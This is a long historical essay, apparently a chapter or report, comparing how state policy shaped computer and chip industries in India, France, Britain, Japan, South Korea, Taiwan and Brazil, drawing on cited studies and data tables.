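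IBM could have stayed in India with a 40% stake, although MIT describes its departure as a ban. The British company ICL accepted those terms. The American company Burroughs, which had wanted a wholly owned subsidiary, agreed to a joint venture with the Tata group in 1977.

IBM had little to lose financially by refusing India's demands, because India provided only 0.07% of its net income. Nigeria and Indonesia were also making demands, and IBM feared that a concession to India would encourage other countries. Brazil later got Digital and Hewlett-Packard to accept its terms because its market was large. India's market was too small to give it similar leverage over the industry's leader, though it was large enough to win over smaller companies.

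### Who filled the gap?

Negandhi and Palia reproduce figures that the political scientist Joseph Grieco collected on new computer installations. The table leaves out some smaller suppliers and direct imports.

| | 1960–66 | 1967–72 | 1973–77 | 1978–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 31 | 106 | 6 | – |
| ICL | 2 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| ECIL | – | 5 | 77 | 98 |
| Four private Indian firms | – | – | – | 742 |
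| Average delay of foreign models (years) | 4.4 | 8.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Hindustan Computers Limited (HCL), a joint venture with the state government of Uttar Pradesh, was the biggest of the private firms, with 390 machines installed. DCM Dataproducts, an offshoot of a textile company, installed 265. The other two were the Operations Research Group and International Data Machines, which former IBM employees had founded with IBM's help. Wipro, until then a cooking-oil company, entered the business soon afterwards. By 1980 the first four firms employed about 1,900 people, nearly twice as many as ECIL's computer division.

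Computer installations in India rose from about 38 a year in 1973–77 to about 320 a year in 1978–80, and Indian firms supplied 87% of the later machines. The timing suggests that something other than the policy of making IBM share or leave caused this growth, because IBM had almost stopped installing new systems before it left. IBM accounted for only 3% of new installations in 1973–77, which gave ECIL most of the advantages of a protected market, but ECIL supplied just 77 machines in those years.

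In 1978 the government also began to license private companies to make small computers, just as cheap microprocessors were making them much easier to build. Aspray's *The Role of Policy in the Rise of the Indian Software Industry* reports that the 1978 rules prohibited foreign brand names and allowed foreign know-how only in peripherals such as printers. Private Indian firms were therefore still protected from foreign rivals, but they could now compete with ECIL. Opening the market to them probably mattered more than IBM's departure. The rise in the number of computers is also less dramatic than it looks, because the count treats a desktop machine and a mainframe as equal.

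The average delay between a computer model's launch in the US and its arrival in India fell from 8.3 years to 2.6. The delay was long in 1967–72 because IBM and ICL were bringing in second-hand machines, and it shortened when Indian buyers imported newer ones directly. India gained by moving away from reconditioned IBM 1401s. Negandhi and Palia conclude from the shorter delay that Indian firms narrowed the technology gap, but their figures cover only foreign computers, so they don't show how good Indian computers were.

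Their other measure is the cost of memory. One bit cost 93 cents on the IBM 1401 of 1960, 14 cents on ECIL's TDC-316 of 1975 and 6 cents on DCM's Galaxy 11 of 1978. But memory became cheaper everywhere in those years, so a fair test would compare the Indian machines with American ones of the same date. Even IBM's 360/40 of 1965 had cheaper memory, at 21 cents a bit, than ECIL's TDC-312 of 1974, at 25 cents.

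### What did computer buyers pay?

The private manufacturers kept growing in the 1980s. *Information Technology in India* (Dedrick and Kraemer, 1993), which IBM's Asian arm helped to fund, reports that hardware production grew by over 70% a year from the early 1980s. Prices fell sharply after the middle of the decade, and Indian firms were selling PCs with Intel's 386 processor soon after such PCs appeared in rich countries.

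Indian prices were still about two and a half times the world level. This estimate is rougher than Luzio and Greenstein's for Brazil, which adjusted for quality, but it suggests that Indian buyers were no better off than Brazilian ones. Indian manufacturers mostly assembled imported components and added little value.

India's computer makers were also too small. The country had more than 200 PC makers by the early 1990s, partly because of a 1969 law against monopolies. Under the law, a company needed government permission to expand if it had assets of more than Rs 20 million, had financial ties to a company of that size, or had over 60% of the Indian market for any product. Brazil's industry was fragmented too, but India also discouraged successful firms from growing.

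Expensive hardware also hurt the software companies. They had to pay more for the computers they programmed on, and few Indian businesses needed software because few could afford a computer. These effects are hard to reconcile with the claim that protection created the software industry.

### Where did the software industry come from?

India's software exports grew from $4 million in 1980 to about $98 billion in 2014–15. One explanation is that protection and IBM's exit gave Indian firms room to develop. Another is that companies grew despite a hostile government, then expanded rapidly once it liberalised. Banerjee sees the whole services industry as a retreat from the independent computer industry that India had wanted and outside powers had blocked.

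India's software exports began while IBM was still in the country, so its exit cannot have started them. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), long India's biggest software company, began in the late 1960s as a computer centre with two leased IBM machines. Dossani (2005), in *Origins and Growth of the Software Industry in India*, dates the first exports to 1974, when Burroughs asked TCS, its Indian sales agent, to send programmers to the United States to install software for a customer. Other firms then did the same. IBM's later exit could not have protected these firms from competition in America, where they did their work.

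Protection did shape the software business in two less direct ways, neither of which officials intended. Burroughs set up its joint venture with Tata because India would not let it own a subsidiary outright. By 1980 this venture, later called Tata Infotech, and TCS together accounted for 63% of India's software exports. Patni wanted to sell American minicomputers in India but could not get enough foreign currency to import them, so it hired programmers to write software for export. Several of them left to found Infosys, which became one of the country's largest software firms.

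Dossani accepts that the rules unintentionally sheltered big Indian companies from multinationals and start-ups, but he rejects the idea that policy created the software industry. Until 1984, software exporters faced import duties of 135% on hardware and 100% on software, and could not get bank loans because the government did not recognise software as an industry. Firms got round these obstacles by sending people abroad, which required little equipment but taught the firms little about designing or managing whole projects.

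Rajiv Gandhi became prime minister in October 1984 and announced a new computer policy within weeks. He cut both duties to 60%, made software firms eligible for bank loans and let foreign companies own export businesses outright. Texas Instruments arrived in 1985 and got permission for a satellite link between Bangalore and Dallas, so that engineers in India could work with colleagues in America without leaving home. If these reforms caused the boom, exports should have grown faster after 1984. Mistree, who argues that they were crucial, gives figures that imply the following growth rates:

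| Period | Exports at start ($m) | Exports at end ($m) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1985 | 4 | 27.7 | 47% |
| 1985 to 1989–90 | 27.7 | 105.4 | 31% |
| 1989–90 to 1994–95 | 105.4 | 480.9 | 35% |
| 1994–95 to 1999–2000 | 480.9 | 4,000 | 53% |
| 1999–2000 to 2004–05 | 4,000 | 17,700 | 35% |

Growth was slower in the five years after the reform than in the five before it. That doesn't show that the reform failed, since a few contracts can double an industry worth $4 million, and sustaining 31% growth from a larger base is harder. But there was no sudden take-off in 1984. *History of Computing in India, 1955-2010* (Rajaraman, 2014) lists 1970, 1978, 1991 and 1998 as the turning points in Indian computing, but not 1984.

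Better evidence that the reform worked comes from the number of software firms, which rose from 35 in 1984 to 700 in 1990, and from the kind of work they did. Programmers increasingly wrote whole programs in India instead of filling in at a client's office abroad. The computer industry's adoption of the Unix operating system and the C language in the mid-1980s also contributed, because it let a programmer with an inexpensive workstation write software for a client who owned a different make of machine. Without this change, Indian firms would have needed to import many kinds of expensive computer. Later in the decade, the government reversed part of the reform by raising the duty on software to 110%.

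India's software industry grew fastest in the late 1990s, when companies worldwide needed many programmers to fix the Y2K date problem and prepare their systems for the euro. India was ready partly because the government had paid for technical colleges, satellite links and software parks with reliable electricity. Mistree cites this support as evidence against the view that the industry succeeded because officials ignored it. Software firms in many poor countries also needed little capital and sold a product that officials barely understood, yet few of those countries had a comparable boom.

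CDDRL's *State Coordination and the Success of India’s Software Sector*, a summary of work by Mistree and Rehana Mohammed at Stanford, offers a plausible reason why the same government did so much better with software. A computer manufacturer needed several ministries to agree on tariffs, chip imports, factory permits and labour rules, while a software exporter needed help from only one agency. The Indian state coordinated its ministries poorly, which did more harm to computer manufacturing than to software.

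Banerjee's explanation fits the early years best. The United States guarded its computer designs, the lenders of 1958 set conditions, and Washington embargoed electronics during the 1971 war with Pakistan and after India's nuclear test in 1974. But India itself created many of the worst obstacles of the 1970s, including the restrictions on chip imports and the limits on private manufacturers. Banerjee himself attributes part of the change to people within India who preferred quick profits from software to a decade or more of building factories. "Retreat" also doesn't quite describe how the change began, since firms were exporting programmers in 1974, when the official panel still expected ECIL to supply the country.

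Dossani has a stronger case on what India missed. Revenue per software employee was about $16,000 in both 1980 and 1990. By 2003 it had reached $33,000, against $273,000 in Israel and $494,000 in Ireland. The Irish figure reflects multinationals selling packaged products through Ireland, so the gap in skill was much smaller than the gap in revenue. Still, Indian firms sold mostly labour, and software products made up only 8% of exports in 1999. Dossani traces this weakness to the years when India kept out the foreign companies that might have brought in product development.

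India may have gained domestic ownership of its software industry. Indian-owned firms led the industry, while in Ireland foreign companies accounted for about 90% of software exports. Protection probably did more to determine who owned India's software industry than to create it, and may have kept it smaller and less skilled for a decade.

### The supercomputer India could not buy

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy a supercomputer from the American company Cray for monsoon forecasting and scientific research. Such machines can also help design nuclear weapons and missiles. The US government refused to supply the model India had asked for. In 1987 it agreed only to a less powerful one, for weather forecasting and with conditions on its use.

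The Indian government responded by founding the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988, with about Rs 300 million and three years to build a supercomputer. Cray's machines relied on a few very fast processors, which India could neither make nor buy. C-DAC instead connected many ordinary processors and divided the work among them. In a weather forecast, for instance, each processor can calculate conditions in one block of the atmosphere and exchange results with the processors handling neighbouring blocks. This approach works well only for problems that divide neatly, and programmers have to rewrite their software for it.

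C-DAC finished its first machine, the PARAM 8000, on schedule in 1991, for slightly less than ECIL's failed mainframe factory had cost. C-DAC had the advantage of being one agency with one task. It was also free to use foreign chips, and built the PARAM 8000 with transputers, which were processors from the British company Inmos.

The project gave Indian scientists a machine that the US government could not take away or put conditions on, and it trained engineers in parallel computing just as the rest of the world was moving in that direction. But India still depended on foreign chips, and anyone who could cut off the supply could have stopped the next model. The project also did not lead to a sizable supercomputer industry. C-DAC did not get a machine into the TOP500, the standard list of the fastest supercomputers, until 2003, when PARAM Padma, which ran on IBM processors, entered at number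 171. Admirers have nonetheless ranked the early PARAMs among the best computers in the world.

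## Why did state-backed computer industries fare better in East Asia than in Europe?

France faced American export controls twenty years before India did. In the mid-1960s the US government held up sales of the large computers that France's atomic energy authority, the CEA, wanted for designing nuclear weapons. In 1964 the American company General Electric had also taken over France's main computer maker, Machines Bull, which had run short of money. President de Gaulle's government responded in July 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a computer industry under French control.

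Europe started ahead of East Asia in computing. A British company was using a computer for its business accounts in 1951, while Japan still relied heavily on American machines in the late 1950s, and South Korea and Taiwan had hardly any electronics industry in the mid-1960s. Yet by the mid-1980s, the leading computer makers of France, Britain and West Germany all depended on Japanese technology for some of their large computers.

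### France as funder, entrepreneur and client

The French government built its plan around a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), formed from two small manufacturers owned by large electrical groups. It passed over Bull, a much bigger company, because General Electric controlled it. In April 1967, the state agreed to provide CII with several hundred million francs over five years, mostly as research contracts and loans, and CII agreed to develop a range of mid-sized computers. Robert Galley, who came from the atomic energy authority, ran the government office in charge of the plan. A new public institute, IRIA, handled longer-term research.

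This was a small budget for competing with IBM. At about five francs to the dollar, 500 million francs would have been worth about $100 million. IBM spent about $5 billion on its System/360 computer family, announced in 1964, although much of that went on factories and equipment. CII started by building a Californian company's computer under licence and selling it as the CII 10070.

According to Laureen Kuo's archival study, *Plan Calcul* (2022), French officials hoped CII would become an ordinary industrial company. They wanted to avoid what the French call an arsenal system, in which the state orders a product, pays for its development and then buys it, as it would a warship. But the state's role grew until it was funder, entrepreneur and client, and Kuo concludes that the plan shrank into a state arsenal programme for information technology.

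The state's roles as funder, planner and customer reinforced one another. CII's industrial owners, chiefly the rival groups Thomson and CGE, were reluctant to risk much of their own money, so the state supplied it. Officials then wanted a say in which machines CII developed, and they pressed other parts of the government to buy them. Kuo's sources include files from 1968 on the choice of computers for air traffic control and for the public works ministry. A company in this position can sell many computers without learning whether anyone would choose them freely.

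French organisations with more freedom to choose often bought from suppliers other than CII. *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions*, by the historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn, reports that the three largest commercial banks never acquired a CII computer. They used IBM for most of their data processing and Bull machines for particular tasks. The CEA and the national computing centre for scientific research insisted on the most powerful machines available from any vendor, while regional university centres accepted CII's less powerful ones. The CEA's preference for foreign machines was especially awkward because its needs had helped to justify the Plan Calcul.

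In 1973 CII formed Unidata with Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands. The three companies planned a single range of compatible computers and divided the models among themselves by size. This could have given each a larger market and spread the cost of development. But CGE competed with Siemens in other businesses and disliked the alliance, and many in France feared that Siemens would dominate it. In 1975 the government of a new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, pulled CII out and arranged a merger with Honeywell-Bull. Honeywell, another American company, had bought General Electric's computer business in 1970. French shareholders held 53% of the merged company and Honeywell 47%. France had excluded Bull from its plan nine years earlier because Bull was American-controlled, but its champion was now part of a company that relied heavily on American technology. The state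 nationalised the company in 1982.

### Britain and the Soviet bloc

Britain also backed a single firm. In 1968 the government encouraged a merger that created International Computers Limited (ICL), the largest computer maker outside the United States. It took a stake of about 10%, gave ICL £13.5 million for research and favoured the company in government purchases. ICL had strong engineering and many private customers, so it relied less on the state than CII did. However, it inherited several incompatible product lines and had to support each line's customers while developing a new range, which it launched only in 1974. ICL nearly collapsed in 1981, and the government guaranteed £200 million of its loans. That year ICL turned to Fujitsu for chips and large-computer technology, and in 1990 Fujitsu bought 80% of the company.

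The Soviet Union stopped designing its main line of computers independently. Soviet engineers had built good machines, notably the BESM-6 of the late 1960s, but in small numbers and with little software in common. At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet government and its East European allies agreed to copy the architecture of the IBM System/360 so that they could run the many programs written for it. Some leading Soviet designers objected, and several preferred to work with the British firm ICL. The first copies came out in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the System/360's successor. The bloc gained a common standard and a division of labour in which Bulgaria, for instance, specialised in disk drives. But it stayed years behind because its engineers had to work out each IBM design before they could reproduce it, and export controls kept them from buying the best components.

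### How Japan bargained with IBM

Japan began by limiting imports. The government rationed foreign currency, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) tried to keep out American machines such as the IBM 1401, a popular business computer. The tariff on computers from most trading partners was still 15% after a cut in 1964, according to Marie Anchordoguy's *Mastering the market* (1988). Government offices and national universities gave priority to Japanese machines. Anchordoguy estimates that the government bought or rented about a quarter of Japanese-made computers in the 1960s, so manufacturers still had to find private customers for most of their output.

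MITI then used access to the market to obtain IBM's patents. IBM owned its Japanese subsidiary outright, but Japan's currency laws prevented the subsidiary from sending royalties and fees to its parent. From 1956 IBM sought approval for an agreement that would allow these payments, but MITI withheld it while IBM refused to license its basic patents. The two sides settled in late 1960. Under the terms reported in IPSJ Computer Museum's *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM* (2020), Japanese companies could use IBM's current and future patents for five years, paying royalties of 5% on machines and 1% on components. Eight manufacturers had initialled agreements by November, and others followed.

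IBM also agreed to wait before making computers in Japan, which delayed local production of the 1401 until 1963 and gave Japanese manufacturers time to develop competing models (Shimamoto 2021, *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*). Japan let IBM keep full ownership of its local business, which India later refused to do, and asked for patents and the production delay instead. Japan also offered IBM a much more promising market than India did.

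Japanese companies needed more than patents to build a whole computer system. Aoki (2018) notes in *Sperry Rand's Progress in the Japanese Computer Market and Negotiations with Toshiba* that the Japanese manufacturers came from electronics and telecommunications, whereas IBM and Sperry Rand had grown out of office machinery. The Japanese companies were therefore weak in software and in peripherals such as printers. Between 1961 and 1964, many of them arranged to obtain technology from IBM's American competitors.

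### The rental company

IBM rented its computers to customers, which made it hard for smaller manufacturers to compete, because a company that rents out a computer recovers the cost of building it only over several years. In August 1961, MITI and the manufacturers set up the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC) to deal with this delay. When a customer wanted a Japanese computer, JECC bought it from the manufacturer and rented it out.

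JECC charged a monthly rent of 1/44 of the purchase price. For a ¥44 million computer, the manufacturer would receive the full price straight away, and JECC would collect ¥1 million a month. A manufacturer that rented out 100 such machines itself would have tied up ¥4.4 billion at the start and collected only ¥1.2 billion in the first year.

JECC paid manufacturers up front but did not protect them from dissatisfied customers, so they still had a reason to build good computers. *Establishment of Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC)* (IPSJ Computer Museum, 2020) says that a customer could return a machine after the first year with three months' notice, and the manufacturer then had to buy it back at its remaining book value. If JECC wrote off the machine in the example evenly over 44 months, the manufacturer would have to pay ¥29 million for a machine returned after 15 months.

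In *Computers, Inc* (1989), Anchordoguy gives JECC a key role in helping young Japanese firms compete with IBM. JECC's loans, which came partly from a state investment programme, were a more important form of public support than any government share of its capital. Anchordoguy calculates the subsidy as the difference between the interest JECC paid on loans from the state-owned Japan Development Bank and what the manufacturers would have paid private banks at the prime rate. Accounts of JECC's ownership differ. The museum describes its capital as split equally between the government and seven manufacturers, while Shimamoto describes the seven as its funders.

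### Why the computer makers did better than the aircraft makers

In October 1960 MITI proposed something closer to the Plan Calcul, merging all computer production into one state-sponsored company, partly because the finance ministry disliked giving money to many separate firms. The manufacturers refused. MITI therefore left production to competing firms, gave rentals to JECC, and subsidised joint research on large computers. In the first joint project, FONTAC, Fujitsu, Oki and NEC shared up to ¥350 million and completed a large computer in 1964. It never went on sale, but the firms used what they had learned in their own competing products.

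Shimamoto compares this with Japan's attempt to build an airliner, the YS-11, where MITI did get its single company. That company, NAMC, took charge of design, production and sales, and paid six aircraft manufacturers their costs plus a profit margin to make the parts, as the military did. The manufacturers had little reason to cut costs or to find out what airlines wanted. By the 1969 financial year NAMC had accumulated a deficit of ¥8.6 billion beyond its capital, and it lost another ¥14.5 billion the following year. The manufacturers argued that the government should pay, since they had only followed instructions.

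This comparison is more informative than most between countries because the same ministry ran both programmes in the same years. It is still imperfect, since airliners sell in small numbers and NAMC had to compete abroad against experienced companies, while the computer makers could gain experience at home behind import controls. But the manufacturers' behaviour, especially their indifference to costs, follows so directly from NAMC's contracts that the policy's design was probably a large part of the problem.

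MITI tried again to consolidate the computer makers after IBM announced the System/370 in 1970. By the end of 1971 it had arranged the six companies in three pairs, each of which developed a new series of computers. Shimamoto writes that each pair received about ¥57 billion by 1976, but this is more likely the total for all three pairs, because the budget for the first three years was ¥34.1 billion, and five years at that rate comes to ¥57 billion. At ¥300 to the dollar, that would be about $190 million for six firms. Leaving aside JECC's cheap loans, Japan does not seem to have succeeded by giving each company far more research money than France gave CII.

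By 1968, Japanese computers had overtaken foreign ones in the home market in both sales and machines installed. In April 1976 Japan fully opened the industry to imports and foreign investment, and the surge of foreign computers that some had predicted did not come.

Some of the progress came from following IBM closely. Fujitsu owned about 30% of Amdahl, a company founded by the former IBM designer Gene Amdahl, and manufactured Amdahl's computers, which ran IBM's software. Time's *Pacific Overtures* describes an American insurance company that bought one for $5.5 million, about 19% less than the equivalent IBM machine. Gene Amdahl insisted that the technology was his company's own, so Fujitsu's success in manufacturing did not necessarily make it IBM's equal in design.

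Making IBM-compatible computers also brought Japanese firms legal trouble. In 1982 an FBI sting caught Hitachi employees trying to obtain IBM secrets, and by 1986 IBM had taken Fujitsu to arbitration over its use of IBM software, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Firm Takes Rival to Arbitration*. Japan was never as successful in software as in hardware. *Soft Policies and Hard Competition* (Rapp, 1995) finds that government support failed to produce an internationally competitive software industry, and that foreign producers did well in Japan. India had done much worse than Japan at making computers, but it did better at selling software services abroad.

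We also know less about what Japanese buyers lost than about what Brazilian buyers lost. The policy hurt Japanese firms and universities that accepted an inferior domestic machine in 1963, but none of the accounts here estimates by how much. Okuno-Fujiwara (1991), in *Industrial Policy in Japan*, observes that Japanese policymaking usually considered producers but not consumers.

### Joint research on chips, 1976–80

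As the market opened, MITI moved from protection towards research. It brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba to work on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the putting of a very large number of components on a single chip. The five rivals sent researchers to a joint laboratory, where they worked alongside scientists from a government institute. The companies cooperated only on subjects where they did not need to compete, such as how to make finer circuit patterns, and continued to design and sell their own chips.

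METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, says the VLSI Project cost about ¥73 billion, of which the government paid ¥29 billion. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* puts the total at about ¥70 billion, though a timeline from the same museum gives ¥110 billion. METI credits the project with raising Japan's share of the world chip market from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, and reports that products using its results brought in more than ¥2.2 trillion over five years.

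METI has an interest in this success story, and the rise in market share had other causes. Japanese companies were investing heavily in chip factories, and makers of televisions and video recorders gave them a large market at home. METI estimated that government subsidies to the participants were at most 0.3 to 0.5% of their sales between 1973 and 1984, using miscellaneous income as a stand-in because Japanese companies did not have to report subsidies separately. The small subsidy may have had a large effect because it solved a problem the companies all shared, or they may have done almost as well without it.

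Okuno-Fujiwara doubts that industrial policy played a critical role in restructuring Japan's economy, and thinks that recent policy mattered, if at all, by helping firms coordinate their plans and share information. The VLSI project fits that limited role well. A speaker at a US National Academies meeting recalled that Japan's chip companies did virtually no joint research in the 1980s, the decade in which they took the lead. By the mid-1990s the American industry had regained a narrow lead over Japan's, according to the National Academies' *International Friction and Cooperation in High-Technology Development and Trade* (1997).

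### The Fifth Generation

Until 1982, MITI had mostly helped companies catch up with IBM. That year it started the Fifth Generation Computer Project, which was supposed to put Japan ahead by creating a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence.

Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules rather than step-by-step instructions, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yumi's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. Useful programs would need enormous numbers of such inferences, so the researchers designed special computers that could make many at once. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models of parallel inference machine, one with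 512 processors, and describes the system as the fastest and largest of its type in the world.

Japan's Fifth Generation project spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The spending was nearly twice what the government had put into the VLSI project, not adjusted for inflation. But as the project was ending in June 1992, a *New York Times* story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reported that it had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

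The engineers built working machines, but the advantage of a special machine for logic programs was shrinking because ordinary computers were improving quickly and had far more customers to pay for their development. Artificial intelligence also moved away from hand-written rules and towards systems that learn from data. MITI had committed to one technical path for ten years. Such persistence had served Japan well when it was trying to catch up with IBM, but now it kept the project on a path the industry was leaving.

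The project had some lasting benefits. The *New York Times* credited it with training hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science, many more than the project itself employed. Treleaven argues in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that its main effect abroad was to change how governments organised research, by encouraging them to bring together European companies and universities that had previously had little contact. But $417 million was a high price for these benefits, and they were not what MITI had promised.

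### Memory chips in South Korea

South Korea had its greatest success with a single component, the DRAM memory chip, which holds the data a computer is working on. DRAM is in some ways an easier product for a newcomer than a mainframe. One company's chip can replace another's if it meets the same specifications, so customers can switch to a cheaper supplier without rewriting their programs.

Manufacturing is the difficult part. A silicon wafer costs roughly the same to process however many of its chips work. If a wafer costs $400 and holds 200 chips, each working chip costs $10 when 20% of them work and $2.50 when 80% do. Companies raise this percentage mainly through practice, so a newcomer has to sell at a loss while it learns.

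Samsung announced a major push into memory chips in 1983 and licensed a design from Micron, a small American company that needed cash. Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) entered too. All three belonged to large family-controlled conglomerates that could cover their chip losses with profits from other businesses. The South Korean state had helped those conglomerates grow with cheap credit, and in the 1970s it had set up a research institute that trained semiconductor engineers. From 1986 it also organised and partly funded joint research by the three companies on a more advanced memory chip, much as Japan had done ten years earlier.

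Chip prices collapsed in 1985, and the Korean companies lost heavily. They were lucky that in 1986 the United States, alarmed by Japan's success, obtained an agreement that pushed up the prices of Japanese memory chips. The Koreans could then charge more for their own chips just as demand recovered. By 1993 Samsung was the world's largest maker of memory chips.

Korea also tried to build a complete computer. In the late 1980s, a state institute and four conglomerates developed a mid-sized machine called TICOM from an American company's design and sold it mostly to Korean government offices. Korea's government and some of the same companies therefore did much better with a standard component than with a whole system.

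### Contract manufacturing in Taiwan

Taiwan had smaller companies than Korea and relied more on a public laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). In 1976 ITRI licensed a chip-making process from the American company RCA, as part of a programme with a budget of about $10 million. The process was no longer the latest, but it was good enough for watches and calculators. The deal also included training in the United States for about 40 Taiwanese engineers, who returned to run a pilot factory. In 1980 ITRI turned part of this work into a company, United Microelectronics (UMC).

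In 1987 Taiwan's government helped found Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), under Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. The state supplied a little under half of the capital. Philips took 27.5% and contributed technology and patent rights, and Taiwanese investors, some under government pressure, provided the rest. TSMC made chips only to other companies' designs. A small design firm could use it without building a factory or handing its plans to a competitor, and TSMC did not have to develop products or a brand. Its technology started well behind that of the leading manufacturers, but new firms that designed chips without owning factories needed this service, and they and TSMC grew together.

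Taiwan's method did not work for every kind of chip. In 1994 the government turned an ITRI research project into Vanguard, a company meant to make memory chips, as Samsung did. Vanguard lost money and eventually switched to contract manufacturing.

### Evans's explanation

In *Embedded Autonomy*, Evans attributes Korea's advantage over Brazil and India to the quality of its state. He calls officials autonomous if they are hired on merit, have long careers and can pursue a common goal without individual businessmen capturing them. They are embedded if they also have close, regular contact with companies and so know what those companies can do. Autonomous officials who lack this contact may make plans that no company can carry out, while officials who have the contact but not the autonomy may end up handing out favours.

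He also distinguishes four roles a state can take in an industry. As a custodian, it regulates companies. As a "demiurge", it makes the goods itself. As a midwife, it helps private companies enter a new business, for instance by shielding them from imports. Through husbandry, it continues to help and prod these companies as the technology changes.

India relied mostly on rules and on its state manufacturer, ECIL. Brazil's market reserve drew private firms into making computers, but SEI then spent much of its limited staff time policing imports and had little left for helping those firms improve. Korea both drew firms in and helped them improve. Its officials also had stronger companies to work with, because the conglomerates were already making televisions and other electronics. The conglomerates' strength is a competing explanation for Korea's success, but Evans attributes it partly to earlier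 state policy, so it also supports his explanation.

His account fits the three countries he studied, but France is a problem for it. French officials were highly trained and had close ties to the heads of large companies, many of whom had attended the same elite schools. If coherence and contacts were enough, the Plan Calcul should have gone better. In Japan, MITI ran the computer policy, the airliner project and the Fifth Generation project with much the same staff and connections. The quality of a state may therefore explain why it can carry out a demanding policy at all, but not why it does well with one product and badly with another.

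### Testing the other explanations

Other common explanations are competition at home, pressure to export, the size of the home market, American goodwill and good timing. The main cases compare as follows.

| Country and product | Domestic makers | Main customers | Position around 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, small computers | Hundreds | Brazilian businesses and banks | Three to five years behind on price and performance |
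| France, mainframes | One champion | Public bodies | State-owned and partly reliant on Japanese technology |
| Britain, mainframes | One champion | British public bodies and businesses | Sold to Fujitsu |
| Japan, mainframes | Six | Japanese businesses and public bodies | Competing with IBM and supplying Europe |
| South Korea, memory chips | Three | Foreign electronics companies | Close behind Japan |
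| Taiwan, contract chips | One or two | Chip designers, many of them American | Small but growing fast |

Domestic competition is the best-supported explanation. France and Britain each backed one company, while Japan backed six and did better. Comparing Japan's computers with its airliner also supports this explanation, without the complication of differences between countries. India's computer output rose after 1978, when private firms could compete with ECIL. But Brazil had the most competitors, and they were too small to afford much research. The evidence suggests that a few large rivals do better than either a single national champion or many small firms, though it covers too few countries to show what number is best.

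Pressure to export was not essential, since Japan's computer makers caught up mainly by selling at home. They still had to compete with IBM there, because IBM had a factory in Japan from 1963 and customers could return rented machines. That competition may have put the same pressure on Japanese firms that export markets put on Korean ones. For Korea and Taiwan, we can't separate the effect of exporting from the effect of product choice, because both chose components that foreign companies wanted to buy. The combination may have mattered, since TICOM, a complete system sold at home, did less well, but that is a single case.

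Korea and Taiwan also show that a country does not need a large home market to succeed in chips, though it may need one to succeed in complete computers. By the late 1960s, Japan's economy was larger than that of any single West European country, and among these countries only Japan and the US sustained several strong mainframe makers. In France's smaller market, six mainframe companies might have gone bankrupt. Unidata could have tested whether a larger European market would help, but it ended too soon.

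The role of American goodwill is harder to assess. During the Cold War the United States let Japan, Korea and Taiwan sell freely to American customers while they protected their own markets, and American companies licensed technology to all three. The United States imposed export controls on France, brought a trade case against Brazil and embargoed the Soviet bloc. Goodwill was not enough on its own, since Britain was a close ally and its state-backed computer maker, ICL, still declined. It is unclear whether goodwill was necessary, because all the successful countries had it.

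The effect of timing is just as hard to isolate. Japan had its patents and its rental company in place before the System/360 appeared, while the Plan Calcul began two years after it, when many customers were already committing to IBM's software. But Japan also had a bigger market and more companies, so the separate effect of its earlier start is unknown. Brazil entered microcomputers near the beginning of a worldwide boom and fell behind anyway. In memory chips, Korea had the good fortune of the 1986 agreement, while Vanguard entered eight years later and failed. Timing may explain that difference, but Samsung also had a huge conglomerate to pay for its early losses, and Vanguard did not.

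## Did the technical expertise survive?

Defenders of the old computing drives often argue that the skills outlasted the factories. ECIL's mainframe plant failed and Brazil's minicomputer makers lost their independence, but the engineers took their knowledge to other work. To test this claim, we need to know which skills people acquired, because a country can learn about computers in at least four ways.

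Suppose a bank buys a computer in 1980. The bank's programmers learn to use it by writing software for customers' accounts, and the engineer who maintains it learns to find and replace faulty circuit boards. A rival manufacturer that copies the computer has to work out what every chip does, but not why the original engineers chose it. Only the designers have to decide which chips to use and judge how much memory customers will pay for.

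Far more people use computers than design them, since one design can be used for thousands of machines. A policy that creates a few thousand design jobs but makes computers much more expensive may therefore reduce how much a country's people learn about computing overall.

### Brazil: copying, some design, and a broken line

Under Brazil's market reserve, engineers mostly learned to copy existing designs, though the minicomputer makers also had to attempt their own. The industry spent $154 million on research in 1986. If each researcher cost $30,000 to $50,000 a year, including equipment, that paid for roughly 3,000 to 5,000 people.

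Some of the most ambitious work took place at Cobra, the state-backed minicomputer maker. Cukierman's *Em defesa da Cobra* traces the company's technology to researchers at two universities and the federal data-processing service. In the late 1980s, Cobra's engineers spent about $20 million writing SOX, an operating system that could run programs written for the American system Unix. They had to reproduce Unix's behavior but write the underlying code themselves. According to Cukierman, who worked at Cobra from 1980 to 1985, SOX was the only such system from outside the United States to pass the American compatibility tests.

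Cobra was having trouble keeping its staff even before the market opened. In 1988 its employees drafted a letter complaining of layoffs and of government controls that kept their pay below market rates. They were campaigning against privatisation, so they had reason to emphasise the company's problems, but low pay would plausibly have driven engineers away. A year later the army minister proposed reserving only state purchases for SOX and letting other buyers choose Unix.

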